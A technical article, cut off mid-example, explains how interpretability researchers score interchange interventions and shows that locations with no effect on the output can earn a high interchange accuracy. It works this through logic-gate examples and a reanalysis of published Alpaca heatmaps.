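# When interchange accuracy rewards locations that leave the model's output unchanged

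## How an interchange test is run and scored

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study which internal computations produce a neural network's output, and hope to use what they find to audit language models for safety. In an interchange intervention, one of their standard experiments, they copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another and check whether the output matches the prediction of a hypothesis about the network. Interchange accuracy, which most papers call IIA (for "interchange intervention accuracy"), is the share of input pairs on which it matches. On some pairs, the hypothesis predicts the answer the network had already given, so even a part of the network with no influence on the answer passes the test. How much this matters depends on how researchers run and score the test.

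### Copying a state from one run into another

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. At each layer, a token position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is the *state* at that *location*. The final state at the last position determines the next token, which is the whole answer in the experiments below.

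An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The *base input* is the one on which the model runs while the experimenter replaces part of its state, and the *source input* is the one whose run supplies the replacement. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the state at the chosen location.
2. Run the network on the base input, untouched, and note the answer.
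3. Run the network on the base input again, overwrite the state at that location with the stored one, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read the new answer.

In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the source is a question about the Eiffel Tower's location and the base is a question about the Colosseum's. Without intervention, the model completes the base with "Rome". When the experimenter copies in the layer-20 state from the token "Tower", the model outputs "Paris" instead. If the answer had stayed "Rome", they would have concluded that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network.

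Many papers call this procedure activation patching, but that term also covers other operations, such as overwriting a state with zeros or noise. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and reserving "interchange intervention" for those that insert a value from another input.

### The causal model and its expected output

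The Eiffel Tower experiment tests whether a state can change the answer. The stricter interchange test checks whether the state acts as a specific variable in a specific algorithm, so the researcher must first write that algorithm down. The algorithm, called the *causal model*, is a small, explicit procedure with named variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes.

One example task comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives two bounds and a price, and tells the model to say yes only if the price lies between the bounds, and otherwise no. One causal model for this task has two true-or-false variables. The *lower check* is true if the price is above the lower bound, and the *upper check* is true if the price is below the upper bound. The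 output is Yes if both checks are true and No otherwise.

Other algorithms give the same answers. For example, one could compute the midpoint between the bounds, measure how far the price lies from it, and compare that distance with half the width of the interval. This procedure agrees with the two checks on every possible prompt, so a researcher cannot tell from a network's correct answers which of the two it uses, if either. The algorithms differ only in their intermediate quantities, so the test has to intervene on the network's internal states.

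A swap in the causal model is simple because every variable is known. The experimenter runs the algorithm on the source and notes the value of the lower check, then runs it on the base with the lower check fixed at that value. The upper check still comes from the base. The result is the *expected output*, which the network should give if the hypothesis is right and the experimenter has patched the right location.

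Take as source a prompt with bounds of 6.00 and 9.00 and a price of 4.00. The price is below the lower bound, so the lower check is false. Now swap that value into two different bases, both with bounds of 2.00 and 7.00:

| Base price | Lower check | Upper check | Base output | Lower check after the swap | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | true | true | Yes | false | No |
| 8.00 | true | false | No | false | No |

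With a price of 5.00, both checks are true and the base output is Yes. The swap makes the lower check false, and "false AND true" gives No. With a price of 8.00, the upper check is false, so the base output is already No. The swap makes the lower check false too, and the output stays No.

The variable goes from true to false in both cases, but the answer changes only when the price is 5.00. A pair is a *change pair* if its expected output differs from the base output, and a *keep pair* if the two are the same. In the Colosseum example, an unchanged answer counted against the location, but on a keep pair it counts in the location's favour because the causal model predicts it.

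### Interchange accuracy

The score is a plain proportion. For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[ patched output(*b*, *s*) = expected output(*b*, *s*) ]

where the bracket is worth 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The patched output comes from the network and the expected output from the causal model. A location that gives the expected output on 830 of 1,000 pairs has an interchange accuracy of 0.83.

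The formula does not specify which pairs to use. Wu and colleagues define the sum over every combination of base and source. The more general definition by Geiger and colleagues in 2025 averages over a probability distribution of interventions, which the researcher chooses. Two teams could thus test the same location in the same network against the same causal model and report different scores because they drew their pairs differently. Geiger and colleagues also note that if base and source are always the same input, every swap restores the existing state, and interchange accuracy becomes ordinary accuracy on the task.

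Many patching researchers instead measure how far a patch shifts the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before picking one. Suppose that "Yes" leads "No" by 4 points in the base run and by 1 point after the patch. The model still answers "Yes", so on a change pair interchange accuracy records a failure, just as it would if the patch had moved nothing. The logit difference records a fall of 3 points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends continuous measures because they give partial credit to components with a partial effect. In its view, accuracy is acceptable for confirming an existing hypothesis, where the question may well be whether the model gets the answer right.

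The choice of measure can change which parts of a network appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The last token of the subject's name stood out when effects were measured by the probability of the answer, but much less when they were measured by logit difference.

Logit measures also have a natural zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) uses the average fractional decrease in logit difference, where 0% means that the patch changed nothing. Interchange accuracy has no such zero. The same paper also reports an "interchange accuracy", but defines it as the fraction of predictions that the patch flipped, in experiments where every patch was meant to flip the prediction. This is a different quantity from IIA, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing numbers across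 papers.

### Heatmaps and learned subspaces

Researchers don't know in advance where a network represents a given quantity, so they repeat the test at many locations and plot interchange accuracy as a heatmap, with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues tested seven of the 32 layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, plus the token just before the price as a control. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at the control token cannot contain the result of a check on the price.

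The simplest way to fill a cell is *whole-state patching*, which replaces the entire vector at the location. This often copies too much. If one vector holds both the lower check and the upper check, patching it brings both over from the source, even though only one was swapped in the causal model. Copying selected neurons (single entries of the vector) may fail too, because a network can spread one quantity over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs without error. It has two hidden neurons, each holding a mixture of both inputs. With "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source, swapping the first input's value in the causal model gives "true", but copying the first neuron leaves the network's output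 at "false", because the first input's value is spread across both neurons.

Their remedy is *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It multiplies the state by a rotation matrix, which expresses the same vector in new coordinates. It then replaces some of these coordinates with those from the source run, rotated the same way, rotates the result back, and continues the run. In the tiny network, a rotation of 20 degrees undoes the mixture, and swapping one coordinate then gives the expected output. Nobody can read off the right rotation for a large network, so DAS learns it, using gradient descent over many pairs to bring the patched network's output as close as possible to the expected output. The network's own weights stay frozen. The result is a *subspace* of the state, a set of directions in it, together with an interchange accuracy for swapping that subspace. Alpaca's state has 4,096 entries,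 so the rotation matrix has about 16.8 million, and Wu and colleagues used a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. Each cell in a heatmap made this way shows the score of a subspace trained for that location.

### What researchers infer from a high cell

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts gave an early definition of the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). They studied BERT, an older language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and considered 36 locations (12 layers at each of three tokens). The single variable in their causal model recorded which of two words was more general. Flipping it always flipped the answer, whereas in the price task, flipping the lower check has no effect when the upper check is false,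 because the answer is No either way.

A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method of proposing a causal model, searching for locations that might match its variables, and verifying the match with interchange interventions. The paper already has a heatmap of success rates by layer and token position, which counts only interventions with a change in the output label. Interchange accuracy as a score followed in 2022, and DAS in 2023.

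In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that if the network and the causal model agree on every pair of inputs, the location encodes the variable's value and plays the same causal role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm. Agreement on every pair is rare in practice, so researchers mostly have to interpret a graded score. They take high interchange accuracy in a heatmap cell as evidence that the location carries the variable, and low accuracy as evidence that it does not. Wu and colleagues, for instance, took the high-accuracy cells in their Alpaca heatmaps to show where the model represents its boundary checks.

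That reading holds only if a location without the variable scores low. An introduction to the method by the Stanford AI Lab calls a match between patched and expected output "a piece of evidence" that the location holds the variable, and adds that a state plays no causal role if interventions on it never affect the network's behaviour. On the base with a price of 8.00, a location can fit both descriptions, because the patch can leave the answer at No when No is also the expected output.

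## Why a location that does nothing can score well

Interchange accuracy averages over all pairs in the test set, so an inert location's score depends on how many of them are keep pairs, like the one with a price of 8.00.

### Two accuracies in one score

The *change rate*, *c*, is the share of change pairs in the test set, so 1 − *c* is the share of keep pairs. *Change accuracy* is the interchange accuracy on the change pairs alone, and *keep accuracy* is the interchange accuracy on the keep pairs alone. The overall score is their weighted average:

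IIA = (1 − *c*) × keep accuracy + *c* × change accuracy

Every pair is either a change pair or a keep pair, so this holds for any network, location and test set. Suppose 250 of 1,000 pairs are change pairs. One location gives the expected output on 600 of the 750 keep pairs and 230 of the 250 change pairs. Another location gives it on 740 keep pairs and 90 change pairs. Both have an interchange accuracy of 83%, but their change accuracies are 92% and 36%.

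A *no-effect location* is one where the replacement never alters the model's output on the pairs tested. The patched answer there is always the base answer. If the model answers every base input correctly, that answer is right on every keep pair and wrong on every change pair. Keep accuracy is 1, change accuracy is 0, and the formula reduces to

IIA of a no-effect location = 1 − *c*

This value is the *floor* of the test set. It depends on the share of change pairs, not on the number of possible answers. In a Yes/No task where a quarter of the pairs are change pairs, a no-effect location scores 75%, while guessing would give 50%. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) uses interchange accuracy layer by layer to find where a model encodes logical reasoning, in a task with the answers True, False and Unknown. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, but a no-effect location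 scores 33% only if two thirds of the pairs are change pairs. If half of them are, it scores 50%.

Researchers can calculate the floor before they patch anything. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 paper on DAS that the causal model is fully known, so its output under a swap is known in advance, while the network's is not. Counting the pairs on which the causal model's output under the swap differs from the base output gives *c*.

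The result needs a correction when the model makes mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gets a share *a* of base inputs right, with the same share in keep and change pairs. A no-effect location then matches the expected output on a keep pair whenever the model was right, and on a change pair whenever the model was wrong, because the wrong answer to the base input is the expected one. The floor becomes (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × (1 − *a*). With *c* at 25% and *a* at 90%, that is 70% instead of 75%. Geiger and colleagues avoided this in their 2021 study by using only inputs that the network labelled correctly.

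### Where no-effect locations come from

Such locations are common, and some result from how language models work. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", from Lincroft and colleagues, both start with "The". Later tokens cannot influence the state at "The", so it is the same in both runs, and copying it from one run to the other replaces a vector with itself. Patching the final layer's state at any position but the last also cannot change the answer.

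A vector can also be constant across all inputs. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that an interchange intervention on such a vector never changes the model's behaviour.

In other cases the patched values differ between the two runs, but the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives an example from the MLP, a block of neurons inside each layer of a language model. The activations in this block affect the output only after being multiplied by one weight matrix. If the matrix maps a direction to zero, a patch along that direction doesn't change the block's output, even if the base and the source have clearly different values along it.

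### The AND example in full

To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the two checks in the price task are independent and each true half the time. Swapping the lower check then gives eight equally likely cases. The last three columns show how often three uninformative behaviours give the expected output in each case: keeping the base answer, giving the source's whole answer, and always answering No.

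| Base lower check | Base upper check | Source lower check | Base output | Expected output | Base answer kept | Source's answer given | Always No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| true | true | false | Yes | **No** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | true | No | No | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| true | false | false | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | true | No | **Yes** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
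| false | true | false | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| false | false | true | No | No | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| false | false | false | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | | | *Average* | **3/4** | **3/4** | **3/4** |

The expected output differs from the base output in two of the eight cases (in bold), so *c* is 1/4 and a location with no effect scores 75%.

The entries of 1/2 come from the source's upper check. If the source's lower check is false, the source's answer and the expected output are both No. If the lower check is true, the source's answer depends on its upper check while the expected output depends on the base's, so the two agree half the time.

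Whole-state patching at the last position after the final layer copies the source's answer, because that state determines the next token. Patching the other cells in the same row of the heatmap has no effect. Yet if the model answers every input correctly, every cell in the row scores 75%, including the one that copies the answer. A patch can also disrupt the computation and make the model fall back on a default answer. If that answer is always No, it scores well here because the expected output is No in six of the eight cases.

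Splitting the score shows how differently the three behaviours reach the same total:

| Behaviour | Keep accuracy | Change accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base answer kept | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Source's answer given | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always No | 83% | 50% | 75% |

Change accuracy makes the no-effect location easy to detect. It is much less useful for detecting when the source's answer is copied, because copying gets 75% of the change pairs right without any separate representation of the lower check.

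The exact three-way tie comes from the idealisation. In the real price task, the two checks cannot both fail, because no price is both below the lower bound and above the upper bound. If the price is equally likely to lie below, between or above the bounds, *c* rises to 1/3. A no-effect location and one that copies the source's answer then both score 67%, and a constant No scores 56%. The floor in the Alpaca heatmaps depends on the prompts that Wu and colleagues drew, and their control token measures it.

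### How the causal model sets the floor

A swap changes the causal model's answer only if the variable has different values in base and source and the rest of the algorithm carries that difference to the output. The change rate is the product of the probabilities of these two conditions. In the AND example, the lower check differs half the time, and the difference reaches the output only when the upper check is true, which is also half the time, so the change rate is 1/4.

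If the task uses XOR instead of AND, the output is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Flipping one input then flips the output, whatever the other input is. The swapped variable still differs half the time, but now every difference changes the output, so the change rate is 1/2 and a no-effect location scores 50%.

| Causal model | Swapped value differs | Difference reaches output | Change rate | Floor |
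|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 75% |
| A OR B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 75% |
| A AND B AND C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| A XOR B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |

Changing one input to an AND or OR gate often leaves the output unchanged, because a single false input makes an AND false and a single true input makes an OR true, whatever the other inputs are. Each further condition in an AND halves how often an interchange changes the output, so a location that does nothing would score 97% on a causal model with five independent checks.

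Masking also depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical circuit in which component C computes A AND B. Copying the state of A from a run in which the model behaves correctly into a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong. Copying the corrupted state of A into the correct run breaks the behaviour. A researcher who patches only from the correct run into the corrupted one could therefore conclude that A and B are irrelevant when the circuit needs both. With an OR gate, the pattern is reversed.

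Even for a single task, the floor can vary with the algorithm under test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logic gates and looked for every algorithm that fits them. For XOR alone, they listed 56 formulas built from AND, OR and negation. One of these computes "A or B", computes "not both", and joins the two results with AND. Swapping the value of "A or B" changes the answer on only 5 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the floor for this variable is 69%. The floor for the input A is 50%. Comparing raw scores would therefore give "A or B" a 19-point advantage that doesn't depend on the network.

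Geiger and colleagues give a larger example in their 2025 paper, where the floor can be calculated exactly. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is True if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The causal model checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. Changing the value of the first equality check always changes the output, as in XOR. But two random shapes match only a third of the time, so the check has the same value in base and source more often than not. This gives 2,916 change pairs and 3,645 keep pairs, so the floor is 56%.

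The paper also gives the weights of a small network built by hand to follow this algorithm. Four neurons in its second hidden layer receive only zero weights, so they have the same value on every input. If we proposed these four neurons as the location of the first equality check, their interchange accuracy would be 56%.

### Output labels and the choice of pairs

A question with few possible answers hides many differences in the variable. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues uses a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, with the hypothesis that it computes *x* + *y* first. Take all digits as equally likely and swap the value of *x* + *y*. The floor then depends heavily on what the network has to report about the total:

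| Question | Possible answers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| What is the total? | 28 | 7% |
| Is the total even? | 2 | 50% |
| Is the total 20 or more? | 2 | 82% |

All three rows use the same variable and pairs. When the network outputs the total itself, the answer stays the same only if the two values of *x* + *y* are equal. Outputting only whether the total is even discards most of the differences between them, which raises the floor to 50%.

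The answers to the last question are also skewed. Only 12% of totals reach 20, so the answer is usually No both before and after the swap. A patch that always produced No would score 88%, which is more than a location with no effect would score. The floor rises further when skew is combined with masking. For A OR B with each input true 90% of the time, the swapped input differs on 18% of pairs, and the other input is false on 10% of those. The correct output therefore changes on only 1.8% of pairs, which puts the floor above 98%, and even a perfect location could beat an inert one by only 1.8 points.

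Drawing pairs at random contributes to the problem, because a variable with two values often has the same value in both inputs. This happens in half of the pairs if the values are equally common, and in 82% if one of them occurs 90% of the time. None of these pairs can be a change pair, whatever the rest of the algorithm does.

The source's own answer also does not reliably show whether a swap should change the output. In the AND example, suppose only the upper check is true in the base and only the lower check is true in the source. Both answers are No, but swapping in the source's lower check makes both checks true, so the expected output is Yes. Conversely, if the base's upper check is false, the expected output stays No even when the source's answer is Yes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, assigns fixed source inputs to each base,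 some with the same correct answer as the base and some with a different one. The change rate for a given variable still has to be calculated from the causal model.

Some definitions of interchange accuracy also include pairs that can never test anything. Méloux and colleagues average over every combination of base and source, including each input paired with itself. With only four possible inputs, these self-pairs are 4 of the 16 combinations. Leaving them out lowers the floor from 75% to 67% for AND, and from 50% to 33% for XOR. Self-pairs hardly matter in larger experiments. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 sampled examples, and 0.1% of those were self-pairs.

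### From an exact condition to an average

Keep pairs are a legitimate part of the test. Under the method's theory, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the causal model is an abstraction of the network only if the two agree for all bases and sources. Keep pairs only make this condition harder to meet. A location that carries the upper check as well as the lower one can fail on a keep pair by changing an answer that should have stayed the same. An inert location fails the condition if the set contains even one change pair.

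Méloux and colleagues relied on this condition when they counted only locations with an interchange accuracy of 1. They still found 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms in one small XOR network. Locations with no effect cannot explain that result, because none of them could have scored 1.

The floor becomes a problem when researchers measure the share of pairs on which a location succeeds instead of requiring success on all pairs, because an inert location then gets credit for every keep pair.

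Geiger and colleagues already addressed this in 2021. They called a pair "successful" if the network and the causal model agreed after the swap, and "impactful" if the swap changed the causal model's output. To measure partial success, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair was successful in both directions and at least one pair was impactful. This rules out a location that never changes the answer, but it is a weak requirement because all the other pairs can be keep pairs.

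### Small effects that never reach the answer

For scoring, a location has no effect if patching it leaves the model's answer the same. This includes patches that shift the logits without changing the top token, as well as the case described so far, where the patch changes nothing.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the consequence for MIB and a similar benchmark, RAVEL, both of which rank methods by how often the patched output matches the expected label. When that label is the source's own next token, the output matches only if the token's log odds against each competing token (the logarithm of how many times more probable it is) cross a threshold. A patch gets full credit for crossing the threshold and none for only moving the log odds closer to it.

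How much of a patch's effect interchange accuracy misses depends on how confident the model was in its base answer. Suppose the base answer's lead over the expected answer is spread evenly from 0 to 10 logits across the change pairs. A patch that always reduces this lead by 3 logits flips the answer on 30% of them. With a change rate of 25% and no errors on keep pairs, the location scores 82.5%. If the patch reduces the lead by only half a logit, it flips 5% of the change pairs and the location scores about 76%, close to the 75% it would score with no effect. If the base answer leads by at least 4 logits on every change pair, even the 3-logit patch flips none of them, and the location scores exactly 75%.

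*How to use and interpret activation patching* shows the same thing in GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As the patch moves through the layers, the rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last competitors, but reflects none of the other changes. According to the paper, a discrete measure can make important components look irrelevant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or make one component look decisive because it happened to add the last amount needed to cross it. Redundant components, which can stand in for one another, are especially easy to miss.

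The threshold also hides differences between strong effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports 1,103 cases in which a subspace trained with DAS had an effect above the paper's reference value. The subspace's accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 cases, significantly lower in 13, and not significantly different in 535.

### Tests in which the output should stay the same

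In another common type of experiment, an unchanged output supports the researchers' hypothesis. They propose a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that is supposed to be sufficient for some behaviour, and then patch the components outside it. If the behaviour persists, that is evidence that the circuit can produce it without those components.

Mueller and colleagues run both types of test in MIB. In the circuit part, a method succeeds if patching components outside the circuit barely changes the model's predictions. In the causal-variable part, it succeeds if patching a component has the same effect as changing the variable in the causal model. An unchanged answer therefore supports different claims in the two parts, and only in the circuit part is it evidence that the patched component does not matter.

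In a circuit test, preserved behaviour is informative because patching the rest of the network should have damaged the behaviour if the proposed circuit had left out something essential. This holds only if the inputs are ones where the damage would show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends patching all the components outside the circuit together, and using a wide range of prompts that varies every variable in the proposed circuit.

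Scores in MIB's circuit part also have a zero point, which is the score of an empty circuit. The benchmark takes the circuit's logit difference, subtracts the logit difference left when every component is ablated (overwritten), and divides by the same quantity for the full network, so the full network scores 1. Because a circuit that includes everything would trivially preserve the behaviour, the benchmark measures each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them.

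An unchanged answer in a circuit test supports leaving a component out of the circuit for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show what information the component carries. The component could hold the full result of the lower check while later layers ignore it, or it could hold nothing related to the price. With a base price of 8.00, later layers could even use the lower check from that component and the answer would still be No.

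## What the error looks like in published heatmaps

Wu and colleagues' 2023 Alpaca study reported a floor for each of its hypotheses. For one rejected hypothesis, the floor was about 0.60 and the best cell reached an interchange accuracy of 0.72, which would look like moderate success without the floor for comparison.

### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested four causal models of the price task, all of which give the right answer on every prompt:

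- *Left Boundary* has one variable, the lower check, and leaves the comparison with the upper bound to the output step.
- *Left and Right Boundary* is the model with two checks from the earlier example.
- *Mid-point Distance* is the midpoint procedure described earlier. The swap copies only the midpoint.
- *Bracket Identity* stores both bounds as a single variable and checks the price against them at the end.

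Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99. The bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors at other widths. Within this range, it answered 85% of prompts correctly. For each causal model, the researchers trained subspaces at every fifth layer from 0 to 30, using 20,000 pairs for training and 1,000 separate pairs for the final score. To estimate the floor, they replaced the trained rotation with a random one and repeated the test.

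| Causal model | Floor | Best cell | Position between floor and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.90 | 114% |
| Left and Right Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.86 | 103% |
| Mid-point Distance | about 0.60 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Bracket Identity | about 0.60 | 0.72 | 48% |

The last column treats task accuracy as the ceiling. For Bracket Identity, the calculation is (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48, so the best cell is about halfway from floor to ceiling. The boundary models slightly exceed the ceiling, which is possible because a patch can correct an answer the model would otherwise get wrong.

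Wu and colleagues attribute the higher floor of the two rejected models to the change rate, which is how often the intervention flips the original label. If a random rotation never altered an answer, and Alpaca made errors at the same rate on keep and change pairs, a floor of 0.50 would imply a change rate of 50%, and a floor of 0.60 would imply a change rate of about 36%.

### The same scores on two colour scales

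On a scale from 0 to 1, a cell at the floor of the Bracket Identity heatmap would get 60% of full colour and the best cell 72%, so the whole map would look warm, with little contrast. Wu and colleagues instead coloured each cell by its position between the floor and task accuracy, which gives a cell at the floor no colour and the best cell about half of full colour.

The paper reports "close to zero scores" outside the high-scoring regions of the two boundary heatmaps, which readers can misunderstand if they miss that the scores are scaled. The raw interchange accuracy there is about 0.50. A raw score of zero would mean that the patched model gave the wrong answer on every pair, which takes a strong and systematic effect when there are only two answers.

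The scaling also makes colours hard to compare between heatmaps. The midpoint of the colour scale represents a raw score of about 0.68 in the boundary maps and 0.73 in the other two. A difference of five points takes up 14% of the scale in the boundary maps and 20% in the others.

The result also depends on the scale's lower bound, which the caption defines in one sentence as the score of a dummy classifier that always predicts the most frequent label and in another as the random-rotation baseline. Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a summary of the same study, mentions only the dummy classifier. In a separate check, Wu and colleagues reported a score of 66% for such a classifier. If that figure also applied to Bracket Identity, the best cell would be 32% of the way to the ceiling instead of 48%.

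The difference between the two bounds might also explain why every position in the heatmaps of the rejected models had a scaled score above zero. A trained subspace that only pushed the answer towards the more frequent label would score 0.66, which is a quarter of the way from 0.60 to 0.85. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't break these scores down. The positions might also carry some real information about the bounds.

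The control token comes before the price, so its state cannot contain a boundary check. But it could already hold the bounds, which come earlier in the prompt, or their midpoint. This makes it a clean control for the two boundary models and a weaker one for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity.

### How the test pairs were put together

The floor also depends on how the researchers choose their pairs, and a later notebook shows one procedure in detail. Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), in *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, print sampling code for the Left Boundary model that first picks the expected output, Yes or No, with equal probability. It then picks one of the combinations of base and source that lead to that output:

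| Expected output | Base price / source price, relative to the bounds | Combinations that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | below/between, below/above, between/between, between/above | 2 of 4 |
| No | below/below, between/below, above/below, above/between, above/above | 1 of 5 |

The expected output differs from the correct base answer in 35% of cases (half of 2/4 plus half of 1/5). A no-effect location would therefore score 65% if the model answered every base input correctly. A patch that copied the source's answer would also score 65%, while a constant answer would score 50%. Balancing the expected outputs removes the advantage of a constant answer, but not that of a no-effect location.

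This code is from an experiment with two sources per base, and the original study may have used a different procedure. If the procedure was the same, a location with no effect would have scored about 60% at Alpaca's task accuracy of 85%, ten points above the reported floor. A random rotation could score lower because it still copies part of the state, which can change answers that should have stayed the same. The conclusion about the boundary checks would still hold with the higher floor, since 0.90 is also far above 0.60.

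The notebook also contains two scores that are easy to overrate. One is an accuracy of 0.64, from a test that trains a Left Boundary subspace at token 78 and then patches token 75. There is little reason to expect a subspace fitted at one token to hold the variable at another. If the test pairs follow the recipe above and the model is right on 92% of base inputs, a location where patching has no effect would score 0.63.

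The other test is meant to confirm that a rejected causal model has no good alignment. The code trains a Bracket Identity subspace at the last token, one of the best locations in the original study, but again patches token 75 during evaluation. The resulting 0.68 therefore doesn't test the trained location, and the notebook gives no floor to compare it with.

The 92% figure comes from *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial that repeats the Left Boundary test. The trained subspace at layer 15 and token 80 scored 0.96. The change rate was 35%, so even if all the failures were on change pairs, the subspace would still have given the expected output on 89% of those pairs, while a no-effect location would have given it on none.

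### Inputs that Alpaca gets wrong

Wu and colleagues also tested the Left and Right Boundary model on 1,000 examples that Alpaca answers incorrectly. Task accuracy on this set is therefore zero, but the best cell had an interchange accuracy of 0.71. The researchers suggested that Alpaca uses the same internal mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer.

A location with no effect can also score above zero, though, so zero is the wrong comparison. For example, Alpaca might wrongly answer No when the base prompt has bounds of 2.00 and 7.00 and a price of 5.00. The source's lower check is false, so the expected output after the swap is also No, and the test counts a patch that does nothing as a success. If the price is 8.00 and Alpaca wrongly answers Yes, the expected output is still No, so the same patch fails.

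When there are two possible answers and the model gets the base input wrong, a location with no effect succeeds on exactly the change pairs. Its interchange accuracy is then *c*, the share of change pairs, instead of the 1 − *c* it gets when the model answers correctly. If half the pairs are change pairs, as the reported floor of 0.50 suggests, the floor is 0.50 whether the model's base answers are right or wrong, and the best cell is 21 points above it instead of 71. If 35% are change pairs, the floor on wrongly answered inputs is 0.35.

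The exact floor is uncertain because Wu and colleagues don't describe how they paired these examples. Alpaca may have been wrong on the base, the source or both. It may also err more often on certain prices, such as those near a bound, which would give this set a different change rate from the main one.

The stronger evidence is the correlation of 0.84 between this heatmap and the original one. Subtracting a constant floor from every cell doesn't change a correlation, and no-effect locations all have the same expected score, so they cannot produce a matching pattern of high and low cells. The locations that mattered on ordinary inputs evidently also mattered on inputs the model answered wrongly. If the model also answered the sources wrongly, the correlation is evidence that the high-scoring locations don't merely copy the source's answer, since such locations would now copy wrong answers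 and score below one half. However, a few very high cells can dominate a correlation, so 0.84 is weaker evidence about the rest of the map.

For comparison, when the researchers used only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly, the best cell rose from 0.86 to 0.88, and the new heatmap had a 0.99 correlation with the original.

### High scores from an untrained network

After reviewers asked whether interchange accuracy was well calibrated, Wu and colleagues added two checks. The first, the random rotation, lowered the score for the Left and Right Boundary model at layer 10 and token 75 from 0.83 to 0.53. The two rejected models scored about 0.60 there with the same rotation.

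For the second check, the researchers trained subspaces in the first layer of a LLaMA-7B network with random weights, which got almost none of the prompts right. A location with no effect would score close to zero there, because the network's base answers are almost never Yes or No when they should be. Yet the trained subspaces scored up to 69%, about the same as the dummy classifier's 66%. The subspaces had learned to push the output towards Yes or No without distinguishing between them. The researchers could also train subspaces that pushed the output towards "dog" and "give".

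These scores come from a default answer instead of an unchanged one, so a floor calculated from keep pairs would miss them. Transfer to new conditions exposed them, because interchange accuracy fell to 0% on every robustness check in the study and when the researchers used the subspaces in a second random network.

The subspaces from the real Alpaca transferred well. One set, trained on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, had a best score of 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. When the researchers changed the instruction to require True or False instead of Yes or No, subspaces from the main experiment still reached 0.83.

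A location with no effect would pass such transfer tests, because the unchanged answer is still right on every keep pair in the new prompts. The transfer results make it unlikely that the Alpaca subspaces are accidents of training like those in the random network. The subspaces' distance from the floor shows that they have an effect.

### A location that carries only part of the answer

A score well above the floor can still come from a location that carries only part of the proposed variable. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give an example where the partial score can be worked out exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to judge sequences of six tokens. The correct answer is (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where

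- o1 is true if the third and fifth tokens differ,
- o2 is true if the first and sixth tokens differ,
- o3 is true if the second and fourth tokens are the same.

Each of the three is true about half the time. The model reached 99.7% accuracy, and the researchers discarded the inputs it got wrong.

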